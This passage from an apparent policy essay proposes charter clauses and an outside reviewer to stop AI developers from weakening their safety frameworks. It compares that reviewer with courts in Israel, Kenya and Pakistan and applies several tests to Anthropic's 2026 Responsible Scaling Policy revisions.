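2. A revision that weakens a listed commitment has no effect for 45 days, or until the reviewer has ruled if it opens a case within that time.
3. A revision has no effect if the reviewer finds that it removes or empties a listed commitment. The previous text then continues to apply.
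4. No one may amend this clause, or avoid it by merger or conversion, without the reviewer's consent.

The second paragraph does automatically what DotConnectAfrica had to ask a panel to do. It also lets a company strengthen its framework immediately, which it may need to do after an accident. If the company wrongly labels a revision as a strengthening, the reviewer can treat the revision as never having taken effect.

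Shareholders could sue to enforce the clause, but most have little reason to, so the company should also sign a contract with the reviewer. The contract should cover access to test results, payment several years in advance, and arbitration of disputes between them. American courts review arbitration awards only narrowly, and refuse to enforce them mainly if the arbitrators were corrupt, biased or exceeded their powers. The arbitration terms belong in the contract because Delaware does not let a charter bar shareholders from suing in its courts. The reviewer should hold at least one share so that the arrangement stays within Delaware's limits on binding a board.

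A contract without the charter clause would give the reviewer less power. An arbitrator could find that the company had broken its promise, and might order it to restore the old text or pay compensation. But the revision would still be valid even though it breached the contract, and the company could prefer to pay.

The reviewer also needs a legal form of its own. A trust is suitable because its deed can fix its purpose, bar the company from choosing the trustees, and forbid the trustees to waive the protected commitments. The deed should also say who may sue trustees who neglect their duties, because otherwise a reviewer that approved everything would face no consequences. Anthropic's Trust already has some of these features, so the company could give it the reviewer's role and pay for technical staff, as long as the people who want a revision cannot vote to abolish it.

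Anthropic's new share structure would make such a clause unusually easy to adopt. The board would have to propose it, and the founders' 50.1% would then probably be enough to carry the shareholder vote. The founders could bind themselves and every later board in a single meeting. Without the fourth paragraph, though, the clause would give little protection, because the founders and the board could delete it just as quickly.

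Suppose a developer with this clause publishes a revision that drops its last stop condition and announces a release for the following week. The old framework still applies during the waiting period, so the release would violate the charter. The reviewer can ask a court to forbid the release while the case is pending. If the reviewer finds the revision invalid, the stop condition remains part of the framework. In California the company might also face penalties under SB 53 for failing to follow its own framework, though no court has decided which version counts when a published revision is void under the company's charter.

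A statute could achieve all this with less drafting by each company. Like the rules for charities in England and Wales, it would require companies to get approval from a regulator or court before changing registered commitments. It could let employees or members of the public bring a case, and it would apply equally to rivals. A company could not amend the statute, but a legislature could, and developers would be free to lobby for that.

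## When a court voids an amendment but cannot enforce its ruling: Israel and Kenya

A charter clause can make a reviewer's finding legally binding, but someone still has to act on it. Courts that void constitutional amendments face this problem on a larger scale, because the governments they rule against control the police, the army and the budget. Governments usually comply anyway. Three well-known explanations for this lead to different predictions about when they will stop.

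### Why governments obey courts

Alexander Hamilton defended the draft US Constitution in *Federalist* No. 78 (1788) by assuring readers that courts could not threaten their liberty. He wrote that judges would have "no influence over either the sword or the purse" and would need the executive's help even to carry out their judgments. His argument also implies that a ruling works only if the officials who must carry it out do so, and that judges are safest with rulings they can carry out themselves.

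In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast modelled a ruler who can violate the rights of either of two groups of citizens. Each group then decides whether to resist without knowing what the other will do. A group loses something by resisting, and resistance succeeds only if both groups join in.

A simplified version shows why this is hard. Suppose a group loses *L* from a violation and *c* from resisting it. The group expects to gain by resisting only if it thinks the chance that the other group will join in is greater than *c*/*L*. If *L* is 10 and *c* is 4, that chance must exceed 40%. A group that the ruler has left alone has little to lose for now, so it may never find resistance worthwhile, and the ruler can also buy its support. Weingast's solution is for both groups to agree in advance on what counts as a violation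 and to defend each other, since either could be the next target. A constitution can provide that agreement, and a court can announce that the ruler has broken it. The model predicts defiance where one side sees the court's rulings as partisan.

Georg Vanberg's *The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany* (2005) adds that evasion depends on whether voters notice it. Roughly, a government will evade a ruling if its gain is greater than the political damage voters would do if they noticed, multiplied by the chance that they notice. Voters who trust the court will punish evasion more severely, but only if they can see it. Judges know this, and Vanberg argues that they are more cautious when they expect evasion. Compliance may therefore be high partly because judges avoid making rulings that they expect governments to evade.

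### Israel's Basic Laws and the ruling of January 2024

Israel has no complete constitution. Its parliament, the Knesset, has instead passed a series of Basic Laws, which rank above ordinary statutes. Monash Lens' *Israel’s Supreme Court ruling* (2024) explains that there is no special procedure for passing one, so an ordinary majority is normally enough. The Knesset changed its Basic Laws 139 times between 1958 and January 2023, according to research that Supreme Court president Esther Hayut cited in her opinion in the 2024 case.

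In January 2023 Israel's new justice minister, Yariv Levin, announced a plan to weaken the courts. Hundreds of thousands of people protested, and military reservists threatened not to serve. In March Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu shelved a bill that would have let the Knesset override the Supreme Court, according to The Times of Israel's *Coalition scored successes in judicial overhaul*. But on 24 July the Knesset passed another part of the plan, an amendment to the Basic Law on the judiciary. It barred all courts from considering whether decisions by the government, the prime minister or other ministers were reasonable. Judges had long used that standard to void extreme decisions, including some appointments.

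All fifteen judges heard the challenge, for the first time in the court's history. On 1 January 2024 they struck down the amendment by eight votes to seven. The court had never before annulled a Basic Law or an amendment to one.

The vote was narrow, but the judges agreed much more widely about the court's power. The abstract of *Movement for Quality Government in Israel v. The Knesset* (Hayut 2024) and the Israel Democracy Institute's *What Was the Supreme Court's Ruling* both count twelve judges who held that the court may review Basic Laws and intervene in extreme cases. The Israel Religious Action Center's *The Supreme Court Preserves the Reasonableness Doctrine* counts thirteen. Hayut names only two colleagues, Noam Sohlberg and David Mintz, who thought the Knesset's power had no limits. The thirteenth judge presumably accepted some limit without fully endorsing the majority's position.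 On either count, at least four judges who voted to keep this amendment thought the court could void a more extreme one.

Under Hayut's test, the Knesset exceeds its constituent power if a Basic Law denies or plainly contradicts the core characteristics of Israel as a Jewish and democratic state. The democratic characteristics are free and equal elections, core human rights, the separation of powers, the rule of law and an independent judiciary. The Jewish characteristics include the right of every Jew to immigrate and the place of the Hebrew language. Others can be added if they are equally important. A Basic Law can fail the test by openly renouncing one of these characteristics or by severely harming it in practice.

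Hayut rejected both a looser test, whether the harm was disproportionate, and a stricter one suggested by the Knesset's legal adviser, whether the amendment turned Israel into a dictatorship. She thought this amendment failed because it removed reasonableness review from every decision of the government and its ministers, in a country with few other checks on them.

The government's lawyers objected that Israel had neither an eternity clause nor a complete constitution whose structure a court could protect. Hayut replied that review was more necessary because Basic Laws were easy to change, and that the court should reconsider its role if the Knesset ever adopted a demanding amendment procedure. The lawyers also argued that no judgment could stop a Knesset determined to destroy democracy. Hayut answered that the destruction might come in stages and that a court might stop it partway. This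 is reasonable, but it assumes that the government will obey the early rulings.

The dissenters gave different reasons. Sohlberg and Mintz denied that the court had any power to review Basic Laws, and Sohlberg added that even if it did, it should use that power only when the judges broadly agreed. According to IRAC, three judges would have kept the amendment by reading it narrowly, much as German judges have done. Sohlberg also suggested a compromise, which Hayut declined, in which the court would void the amendment but promise to use only the older, milder reasonableness test against ministers.

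### What Israel's government did next

Before the ruling, ministers had threatened to ignore it, according to JURIST's *Israel Supreme Court strikes down key component of proposed judicial reforms* (2024). Levin accused the judges of taking the powers of all three branches. But the government did not pass the amendment again, and judges continued to hear claims that ministers had acted unreasonably.

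This is less impressive than it sounds, because the judges could carry out the ruling themselves by continuing to hear cases, which gave ministers few chances to obstruct it. Israel was also at war after the Hamas attack of October 2023, which had pushed the judicial plan off the agenda. The court's position was fragile too. Hayut and another judge in the majority, Anat Baron, had already retired and could still vote only because the law allowed them a short time to finish their cases. Among the judges still serving, seven had voted to keep the amendment and six to void it.

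Levin could resist much more effectively when the court needed his cooperation. By custom, the longest-serving judge becomes the court's president, and after Hayut that was Isaac Amit. Levin refused for more than a year to let the Judicial Selection Committee choose a president. After the court ordered him to convene it, the committee elected Amit on 26 January 2025 with Levin absent. The business newspaper Globes reports that Levin then stayed away from Amit's swearing-in and refused to sign his letter of appointment or publish the appointment in the official gazette. He later cited the missing formalities as proof that Amit was not the president.

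On 7 June 2026 three judges unanimously ordered Levin to work with Amit wherever the law required them to act together. They held that he could not rely on defects he had caused himself. The news site Arab 48 (2026) reported that they also ordered him to pay 30,000 shekels in legal costs, and that the court then had 11 judges instead of 15. Levin replied that a minister should cooperate with the court's president "when there is a president".

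Two days later he withdrew his objection to the gazette notice, as Glickman (2026) reported for Israel's Channel 13, but said he would still not recognise the appointment. After a separate order to fill vacancies, he published candidates for some of the district courts. He was complying only partly and under protest, and the delay served his purpose. By September more than fifty judicial posts were vacant nationwide.

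The cabinet came closer to open defiance in a dispute over the regulator of commercial broadcasting. In June 2026 it resolved not to respect the terms of an interim court decision on the regulator's membership, according to Sharon's *High Court annuls controversial government appointments to broadcast regulator*. The cabinet secretary later claimed that ministers had only expressed "sharp criticism" and had not said they would disobey. His denial suggests that even this government thought admitting to defiance would hurt it politically, as Vanberg's account would predict. In September the court annulled three of the government's appointments to the regulator.

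### The fight over who chooses the judges

In March 2025 the Knesset passed an amendment to change how Israel selects judges, taking effect only after the next election. Lawyers chosen by the governing coalition and the opposition would replace the bar association's two representatives on the nine-member selection committee. Each political side would have a veto over Supreme Court appointments, and after a year of deadlock each could effectively choose one judge. The three Supreme Court judges on the committee would lose their collective veto.

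Nine of the court's eleven serving judges strongly criticised the amendment when they heard challenges to it in June 2026. According to the news site Srugim, Levin wanted the Knesset to vote at once on a resolution declaring that the court had no authority over Basic Laws and that any ruling against this amendment would be void. Simcha Rothman, a leading supporter of the judicial plan, suggested that if the court struck down a future override law, a new coalition could create a constitutional court above the existing court.

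The autumn election then changed the majority in the Knesset. On 18 November a bill to restore the old selection system passed a preliminary vote by 63 to 47 (Karmel, *Knesset backs repeal of law politicizing the selection of judges*). It passed its first reading by 60 to 43 in a session that ended on 1 December, and has two more readings to go (Rosenberg, 2026, *Knesset moves to dismantle Netanyahu government’s judicial reforms*). The new majority, led by Gadi Eisenkot, had not yet formed a government. A legal adviser to the committee handling the bill called it lawful but not the preferred way to make such a change. If the bill passes, the judges may never have to test whether ministers would obey a ruling on the 2025 amendment.

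Of the three accounts, Hamilton's best explains why the 2024 ruling held while the orders about appointments met months of resistance. Weingast's model, in its strict form, explains events less well. Israelis never agreed on the limits of government power, and much of the country thought the court itself had exceeded them, yet protests by one side were enough to make Netanyahu shelve the override bill. Who protested mattered as much as how many did, because the protesters included reservists whom the army needed.

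### Kenya's Building Bridges bill

In 2018 Kenya's president, Uhuru Kenyatta, made peace with his main rival, Raila Odinga, after a disputed election. Their Building Bridges Initiative (BBI) led to a bill proposing 74 constitutional amendments, including ones to create the post of prime minister and 70 new constituencies. Kenyatta argued that the bill would share power among competing ethnic groups. His deputy, William Ruto, warned of an all-powerful presidency (Kiplagat, 2022, *In Kenya, supreme court blocks president's push for constitution change*).

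The bill's promoters used the popular initiative, which lets citizens propose an amendment if a million registered voters sign it. Most county assemblies and both houses of Parliament approved the bill. The main remaining step was a referendum.

On 13 May 2021 five High Court judges stopped a constitutional amendment bill. They held that the basic structure doctrine applied in Kenya, and that only the people could change the constitution's essential features. Such a change would require civic education, public participation, a constituent assembly and a referendum. They also held that a president could not use the popular initiative. In August the Court of Appeal upheld the ruling by five votes to two and affirmed the doctrine, according to JURIST's *Kenya appellate court affirms high court judgment invalidating constitutional amendment bill* (2021).

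The Supreme Court decided the final appeal on 31 March 2022. Six of its seven judges rejected the basic structure doctrine, and Mohammed Ibrahim dissented. JURIST's *Kenya Supreme Court invalidates constitutional amendment bill* (2022) reports that the majority thought the constitution's chapter on amendment already gave enough protection. That chapter requires a referendum for changes to listed subjects, such as the bill of rights, the president's term and the independence of the judiciary. The majority also thought the High Court's four steps applied to making a new constitution, not to amending the existing one.

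The judges nevertheless stopped the bill, because a president may not start a popular initiative and Kenyatta had started this one. The initiative exists for citizens who lack a president's access to Parliament. Reports of the vote differ, apparently because they describe separate questions. Kenyans.co.ke lists only Njoki Ndung'u as dissenting on the president's role, while Business Today's *BBI what the Supreme Court ruled on 7 key questions* adds Isaac Lenaola, who agreed that a president may not use the initiative but did not accept that Kenyatta had started this one.

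The court also found that the public had not had a proper say on the schedule that allocated the bill's new constituencies. But it gave Kenyatta a partial victory by holding that a sitting president is immune from civil proceedings, as Ombati notes in the *Nairobi Law Monthly*.

Kenyatta complied, and Kenya never held the referendum. He had also complied in 2017, when the Supreme Court annulled his re-election and he called the judges crooks but ran in the new election. Ruto, who had opposed the bill, won the presidential election in August 2022. In 2023 a committee of government and opposition politicians revived some of the bill's ideas, including a prime minister, this time as proposals to Parliament.

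Kenyatta had relatively little to lose by obeying in 2022. His last term was about to end, and the ruling required the government only to refrain from holding a vote, which the electoral commission would have had to organise. If he had defied the court, he would also have faced organised opposition from Ruto, who had a national following and was running for president. This fits Weingast's model, but it makes it hard to tell how much the court's own authority contributed to Kenyatta's compliance.

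The narrow ground probably also helped. Even people with no view on the constitution's essential features could understand the complaint that the president had used a procedure meant for citizens. Ruling on that ground also left Kenyatta's supporters a lawful way to try again. When a reviewer of safety frameworks can reject a revision because the company skipped a required step, it should usually give that reason first.

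### Pakistan removes the reviewer's jurisdiction

Pakistan's politicians gained more say over who leads the Supreme Court before it had voided an amendment. In 2015 a majority of the court claimed the power to review constitutional amendments, although it upheld the ones before it. The 26th Amendment, of October 2024, gave the government a role in choosing the chief justice and limited the post to three years, according to *Major judicial and constitutional reforms*, a summary by the EU's asylum agency (EUAA).

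President Asif Ali Zardari signed Pakistan's 27th Amendment on 13 November 2025, within a week of its introduction. It created a Federal Constitutional Court and gave it the Supreme Court's power to enforce fundamental rights and decide substantial constitutional questions. The new court's decisions bind the Supreme Court, but not the other way round, according to JURIST's *Pakistan dispatch* (2025). A second JURIST dispatch says that the new court does not have to follow any earlier precedent. High court judges may be transferred to another province without their consent, and a judge who refuses can face disciplinary proceedings. Bar and Bench reports that pending constitutional cases moved to the new court.

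India's Parliament had tried to end judicial review of constitutional amendments through section 55 of the 42nd Amendment, which barred judges from questioning amendments but left the same judges to decide whether to comply. Pakistan's Parliament moved that decision to other judges, so anyone who challenges the 27th Amendment now has to persuade a court that the amendment created.

Two Supreme Court judges, Mansoor Ali Shah and Athar Minallah, resigned within hours. Shah wrote that staying would amount to "silent acquiescence in a constitutional wrong" (The Wire, *Pakistan swears in new Federal Constitutional Court*). The government dismissed their letters as political speeches (Firstpost, *'Grave assault on constitution'*). The resignations made the objection public but did not delay the amendment, and the new court began work.

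In Israel and Kenya, the public could compare what the court had ordered with what the government did. Pakistan's Supreme Court never ruled on the 27th Amendment, so the amendment's opponents had no ruling they could demand that the government obey. Weingast's and Vanberg's accounts both suggest that resistance is harder without one. Rothman's idea of a constitutional court above Israel's Supreme Court would have much the same effect.

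### Who could make a company comply?

A reviewer that voids a company's revision would be weaker than these courts in one respect, because a company can release a model without help from a public body such as an electoral commission. But the reviewer would be stronger in another, because a company is subject to courts it does not control. If the reviewer's finding has force under the company's charter, a judge can order the directors to obey it and punish them for contempt if they don't.

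Such an order takes time and needs someone willing to ask for it. Much would therefore depend on what consequences other people could impose on the company for ignoring the finding.

| Audience | What it could do | What it would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Refuse to work on the release, speak out or resign | The finding, and an instruction that contradicts it |
| Investors | Sell shares, vote against directors or sue over misleading statements | What the company told them, and evidence that it was ignoring the finding |
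| Customers | Delay purchases or cancel contracts | Which models the finding affects, and a contract that lets them leave |
| Regulators | Demand documents or seek penalties | Which version of the framework applied on the day of release |
| Directors | Refuse to approve the release | Clear legal advice that the finding binds them |

Directors may be the most dependable of these audiences because they risk personal liability. Delaware lets a company's charter protect its directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for bad faith or a knowing violation of the law. A director who has read a finding that the old stop condition still applies can hardly claim later to have made an honest mistake. Liability would probably do less to deter a breach that only the company's engineers could recognise.

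Staff can act faster than anyone else, since a company needs them to train, test and release its models. OpenAI's employees showed their power in November 2023, after the nonprofit board used its legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned and the directors resigned. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

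That episode gives reason to doubt that staff would defend a reviewer. The employees helped defeat the body meant to supervise the company, and many stood to gain from a planned share sale that the crisis had put at risk. If a reviewer blocked a profitable model, some staff would have similar reasons to side with the company.

A letter by AI company employees in July 2026 is more recent evidence that some staff will take a position together. It does not show that they would give up their pay or jobs to enforce a reviewer's finding, that colleagues who did not sign agree with them, or how they would divide over a disputed revision that their employer called safer. Better evidence would be a promise, made before any dispute, not to work on a release that the reviewer had ruled out.

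Investors and customers have the same coordination problem as Weingast's citizens. A customer that leaves on its own loses access to a good model without changing the company's behavior, while a rival that stays gains an advantage. Large customers could reduce the problem by all including a contract term that lets them leave without penalty once the reviewer publishes a finding that the company defied its ruling. But they would still need to prefer leaving to keeping the model. Governments that buy AI models could have more influence, though a government that wants a particular model quickly may press the company to ignore the reviewer.

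A short, specific finding would be easiest for all these audiences to act on. It should quote the sentence the company tried to remove, declare which text applies, and name the next act that would violate that text, such as releasing a particular model before the reviewer has certified its safeguards. A long opinion about the spirit of the framework would let each audience wait for someone else to interpret it. Continued training in defiance of a ruling is harder to see than a release, so the reviewer would also need staff or evaluators inside the company who could confirm whether training had stopped.

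A company that followed Pakistan's example would change the reviewer before the reviewer could make any finding. It might move disputes to a more agreeable panel, or leave the old panel in place with nothing important to decide. The new panel could then approve every revision, and staff and customers would see only a company following its reviewer's decisions. They would therefore need to agree in advance to treat an unapproved change to the reviewer's powers as a breach in itself.

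## Applying the tests to Anthropic's February 2026 revision

Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026 is a good test case because the company openly removed the policy's main stop condition and explained why at length. Suppose that version 2.2, in force until that day, had given a reviewer the power to void the change.

### What Anthropic changed

The stop condition began in 2023 as a general promise to pause, and by version 2.2 it took two forms. At the start of the policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that kept risks "below acceptable levels". A more specific rule, which Zhu quotes, covered pretraining, the first main stage of building a model. If a new model proved as capable as one that needed the ASL-3 Security Standard (a set of defences against theft), Anthropic would pause training until it had the standard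 in place.

A footnote contained an exception, which GovAI traces to the 2023 policy. There it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened the exception in the second version, so that it might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also press the US government to act.

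In version 3.0, Anthropic replaced both forms with its Frontier Safety Roadmap, its Risk Reports and commitments to delay that depend on what competitors do. It kept its existing safeguards but turned some of the stricter ones it had planned for future models into recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI points out that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals were careless, whereas it now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

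Zhu traced 69 commitments from version 2.2 and found that only nine survived without a material change. Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56 and strengthened four. With 26 additions, that makes 86 material changes. On the strict reading, Anthropic did not identify 58 of them in its own account of about 14,000 words. It did announce the end of the unilateral pause.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

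Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the revision to a collective action problem. If one developer pauses to add safeguards while others carry on without them, the least careful developers set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic gave more practical reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade governments and rivals to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the end. Some later safeguards might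 be impossible for any company to implement alone. Anthropic could have defined them loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would betray the spirit of the policy. It also described the policy as a "living document" that it had always meant to change as models improved.

Another reason GovAI reports, which may be the best one, is that the company has an incentive not to declare that it has reached a threshold if reaching it triggers a pause.

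The critics can reply that a stop condition matters only when stopping is hard, so a company that removes it as that moment approaches has kept it only while doing so was easy. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, which is the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. But it added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Anthropic answers that it wanted to be open about the problem before its models reached the higher levels.

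People also relied on the old promise, as thezvi complained. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose author supports the change in a personal capacity, replies that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might. The author concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast".

GovAI thinks the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking the old promise would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. A pause would also have been a credible warning to the rest of the world, with more effect than a Risk Report in which the company admits to high risk but goes ahead. GovAI also worries that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

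GovAI nevertheless came to view the revision more favourably. It had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and it prefers honesty about constraints to a promise the company won't keep. That argument is persuasive if nobody can enforce the promise, but much less so if a reviewer could.

### A listed core

Suppose version 2.2 had listed the opening commitment and the pretraining rule as closed to revision. Anthropic deleted the opening commitment. Zhu treats the new commitment to delay when Anthropic is ahead as the weakened successor to the pretraining rule, so the company could argue that it had only modified that rule.

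The argument fails because the new commitment is much narrower. It does not cover biological weapons or a close race, both of which version 2.2 covered unless Anthropic invoked the exception.

German judges upheld the wiretapping and bugging amendments by reading them narrowly. A reviewer could not do the same for the revision, because Anthropic explicitly says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic also did not need to delete the rule to gain flexibility, since the footnote already let it relax its safeguards when a rival was reckless.

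Under this analysis, the deletion of the stop condition is void. The Roadmap and the Risk Reports can stand because neither depends on that deletion. Most of the other weakenings would also stand, since the list would not mention them.

### An implied core

Without a list, a reviewer could use Justice Chandrachud's approach from India and consider the stop condition's place in the policy, its purpose and the effect of losing it. Anthropic gave the condition a prominent place, opening the policy with it and, as the changelog shows, reaffirming it when loosening other rules in October 2024.

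The effect of losing it depends on whether the policy was meant to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable (the own-risk reading) or to lower the combined risk from all developers (the total-risk reading).

The opening commitment supports the own-risk reading. So does Anthropic's statement in version 3.0 that the previous policy aimed to reduce its models' "absolute risk levels" to acceptable levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers ...". The footnote supports the total-risk reading, since it allowed for careless rivals. Version 2.2 also called for risk governance to be "exportable", and Anthropic's announcement lists a "race to the top" among the policy's original aims.

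The own-risk reading has better support, because it rests on the commitment that Anthropic put first. The evidence for the total-risk reading is a footnote, one adjective and an account written later. But the footnote shows that "without regard" overstates how unconditional the old policy was, so a reviewer could not simply dismiss the total-risk reading.

On the own-risk reading, the revision destroys the core and is void. On the total-risk reading, the stop condition was one of several means, so Anthropic can argue that it changed the means but kept the core.

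### Object and purpose

The reference date for the object and purpose test is 14 May 2025, when version 2.2 took effect. The policy depended on the stop condition, since crossing a threshold mattered mainly because Anthropic then had to have certain safeguards in place before continuing. The remaining question is whether the policy can still serve its purpose without a stop condition.

The revision fails on the own-risk reading. Anthropic's best defence is that it did not lower any existing safeguard, but it describes the original policy as a way to address risks "not present at the time the policy is written". For those future risks, Anthropic now offers mainly goals, reports and commitments that depend on what competitors do. It could find that a new model poses a high risk, publish that finding and still deploy the model.

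The total-risk reading also includes a pause's effect on rivals. Let *a* be the risk that Anthropic would remove by pausing, and *b* the extra risk if less careful developers gained ground during the pause. A pause reduces total risk only if *a* is greater than *b*, whereas only *a* matters on the own-risk reading.

Anthropic argues that *b* can be the larger of the two. This is plausible in a close race against a reckless rival, but nobody can measure *b*, and it should be small when rivals are careful or far behind. The old footnote roughly distinguished these cases. To justify deleting the general rule, Anthropic would have to show that the exception was unworkable. One argument for this, from GovAI, is that a company that wanted to use the exception would be tempted to claim that its model added little risk, even if it added a lot.

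However, the same temptation exists under version 3.0. Anthropic can still justify going ahead by comparing its risks with those from other developers, though it sometimes needs the Trust's approval. If other companies copy the rewrite, as GovAI fears, the total risk could also rise. The case for deleting the whole rule is therefore weak even on the total-risk reading. But the test is lenient, and a reviewer who gave Anthropic the benefit of the doubt would probably let the revision pass.

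### Procedure alone

A reviewer limited to procedure would check only whether Anthropic followed its revision clause. There is no public sign that the company skipped board approval or consultation with the Trust, and it published the revised text on the day the revision took effect.

The changelog is the revision's weak point. The clause requires a record of the differences, and a strict reviewer could reasonably hold that the brief entry for version 3.0 and the announcement it links to don't provide one, because they leave out dozens of material changes. But Anthropic could fix this by publishing a full list, and the stop condition would still be gone. The revision is therefore valid, perhaps after a short delay.

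### Who could have chosen the purpose?

In 2026 nobody outside Anthropic could choose between the own-risk and total-risk readings of the policy. The Responsible Scaling Officer was responsible for interpreting it and the board for revising it, and the Trust could not impose its own reading on either. No court had a case in which the policy's purpose mattered.

In practice, Anthropic's leadership settled the question of the policy's purpose when it wrote in the new introduction that what matters "is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". The people who wanted the revision chose the purpose that best justified it. They may well have believed that this had been the purpose all along, so even an honest company benefits from defining the purpose early. The 2023 policy could have done so in one sentence, such as "The purpose of this policy is to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable,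 whatever other developers do."

### The four small revisions

A test that voids the February rewrite is of little use if it also blocks routine updates. Anthropic's four smaller revisions between April and July 2026 can serve as controls, with version 3.0 as the starting point. Suppose the listed core of version 3.0 consists of the commitments in Appendix A to delay development and deployment, and the definitions they depend on.

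| Revision | Main change | Listed core | Implied core | Object and purpose | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 2 April | Clarifies the automated-research threshold | Valid, with a justification | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| 3.2, 29 April | Gives the Trust more powers over outside review | Valid | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| 3.3, 26 May | Redefines the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Not covered | Probably valid | Probably valid | Valid |
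| 3.4, 8 July | Narrows the automated-research threshold; fewer staff see full reports | Threshold sent back | Probably valid | Probably valid | Valid |

Version 3.1 shows how even a clarification can affect a listed core. A model that doubled only researchers' productivity might have crossed the old threshold but would not cross the new one, so the company would have to justify the difference. It can do so fairly easily, because doubling research does not necessarily double progress. In the later text's example of a doubling, a normal year multiplies effective computing power by nine, so a year at double the rate would multiply it by 81, as two normal years would.

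Zhu also traced this revision and found that, of 61 commitments, Anthropic left 56 unchanged, weakened four and added one. The redline marked all five changes, but on the strict reading, a reader without it would have missed two. This suggests that reviewers should look at small revisions, even if nearly all of them pass.

In version 3.3, Anthropic raised the threshold for novel weapons in one respect and lowered it in another. Under the old text, a model had to give significant help to threat actors, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, in making weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Under the new text, the model must replace the scarce knowledge of world-leading specialists, but the weapon need only be comparable to COVID-19. Each definition covers some models that the other misses. The change falls outside the listed core, because Appendix A depends only on the threshold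 for automated research. The object and purpose test would probably allow the change on either reading, since the policy still has a threshold for the same danger, which triggers the same safeguards.

Version 3.4 is the hardest of the four. Suppose AI tools double the pace of research while other sources of progress dry up, so that the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic decided this would not cross its threshold, because there would be a good argument that progress would continue at the same rate rather than accelerate. That is a fair point about runaway progress, but a model able to do so much of the research would still be powerful, and progress could speed up suddenly if the other sources recovered. The earlier wording left open whether this case would cross the threshold, so a reviewer protecting a listed core should send the new threshold back for a fuller justification.

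A reviewer could avoid this extra work by leaving definitions off the list, and all four revisions would then pass, but Anthropic could also keep its commitments to delay while redefining the threshold until they never applied. Asking for two justifications in four months seems reasonable if it prevents that. All four revisions pass the procedural test, but so does the February rewrite once the changelog is complete.

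### What voiding would have done

If a reviewer had voided the deletion in February, the stop condition would have been back in force but would not have stopped anything at first. Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and had just determined that its latest model did not cross AI R&D-4. The commitment would have constrained Anthropic only once a model needed the next level of safeguards, which Anthropic had never clearly defined.

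That might have happened within the year. According to GovAI, the automated-research threshold in version 3.0 reused the measure Anthropic had previously applied to AI R&D-5, the level above AI R&D-4. In November, Anthropic told investors it had met the latest version of that threshold. Under the restored policy, it might then have had to pause, invoke the exception, or write the missing safeguards so loosely that it already met them. It had rejected loose definitions in February, but it might have found them more tempting with a valuable model at stake. The reviewer would therefore have needed power over new definitions as well as deletions.

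Anthropic could also have responded by withdrawing the policy, which is voluntary, and keeping the separate documents through which it meets its legal duties. Switzerland came within one vote of a similar step after the *Belilos* judgment. Withdrawal would have embarrassed Anthropic, which had presented the policy as a model for others, but the reviewer would have had a way to prevent it only if a charter clause or a contract covered withdrawal.

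A narrower rewrite seems the most likely result, because the restored text would not have blocked any model immediately and Anthropic would have had time to negotiate. The company could have kept the stop condition along with the new Roadmap and Risk Reports, and let an outside body decide when a rival's conduct justified using the exception. That would have reduced the temptation to understate its own risk. It could also have adopted GovAI's less demanding suggestions, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals and board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level.

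Such a compromise would still have left Anthropic exposed if it paused and the outside body was slow to recognise that a rival was catching up. The body would have needed a deadline for that decision. It would also have needed access to evidence about other developers, which a voluntary agreement with Anthropic alone could not guarantee.
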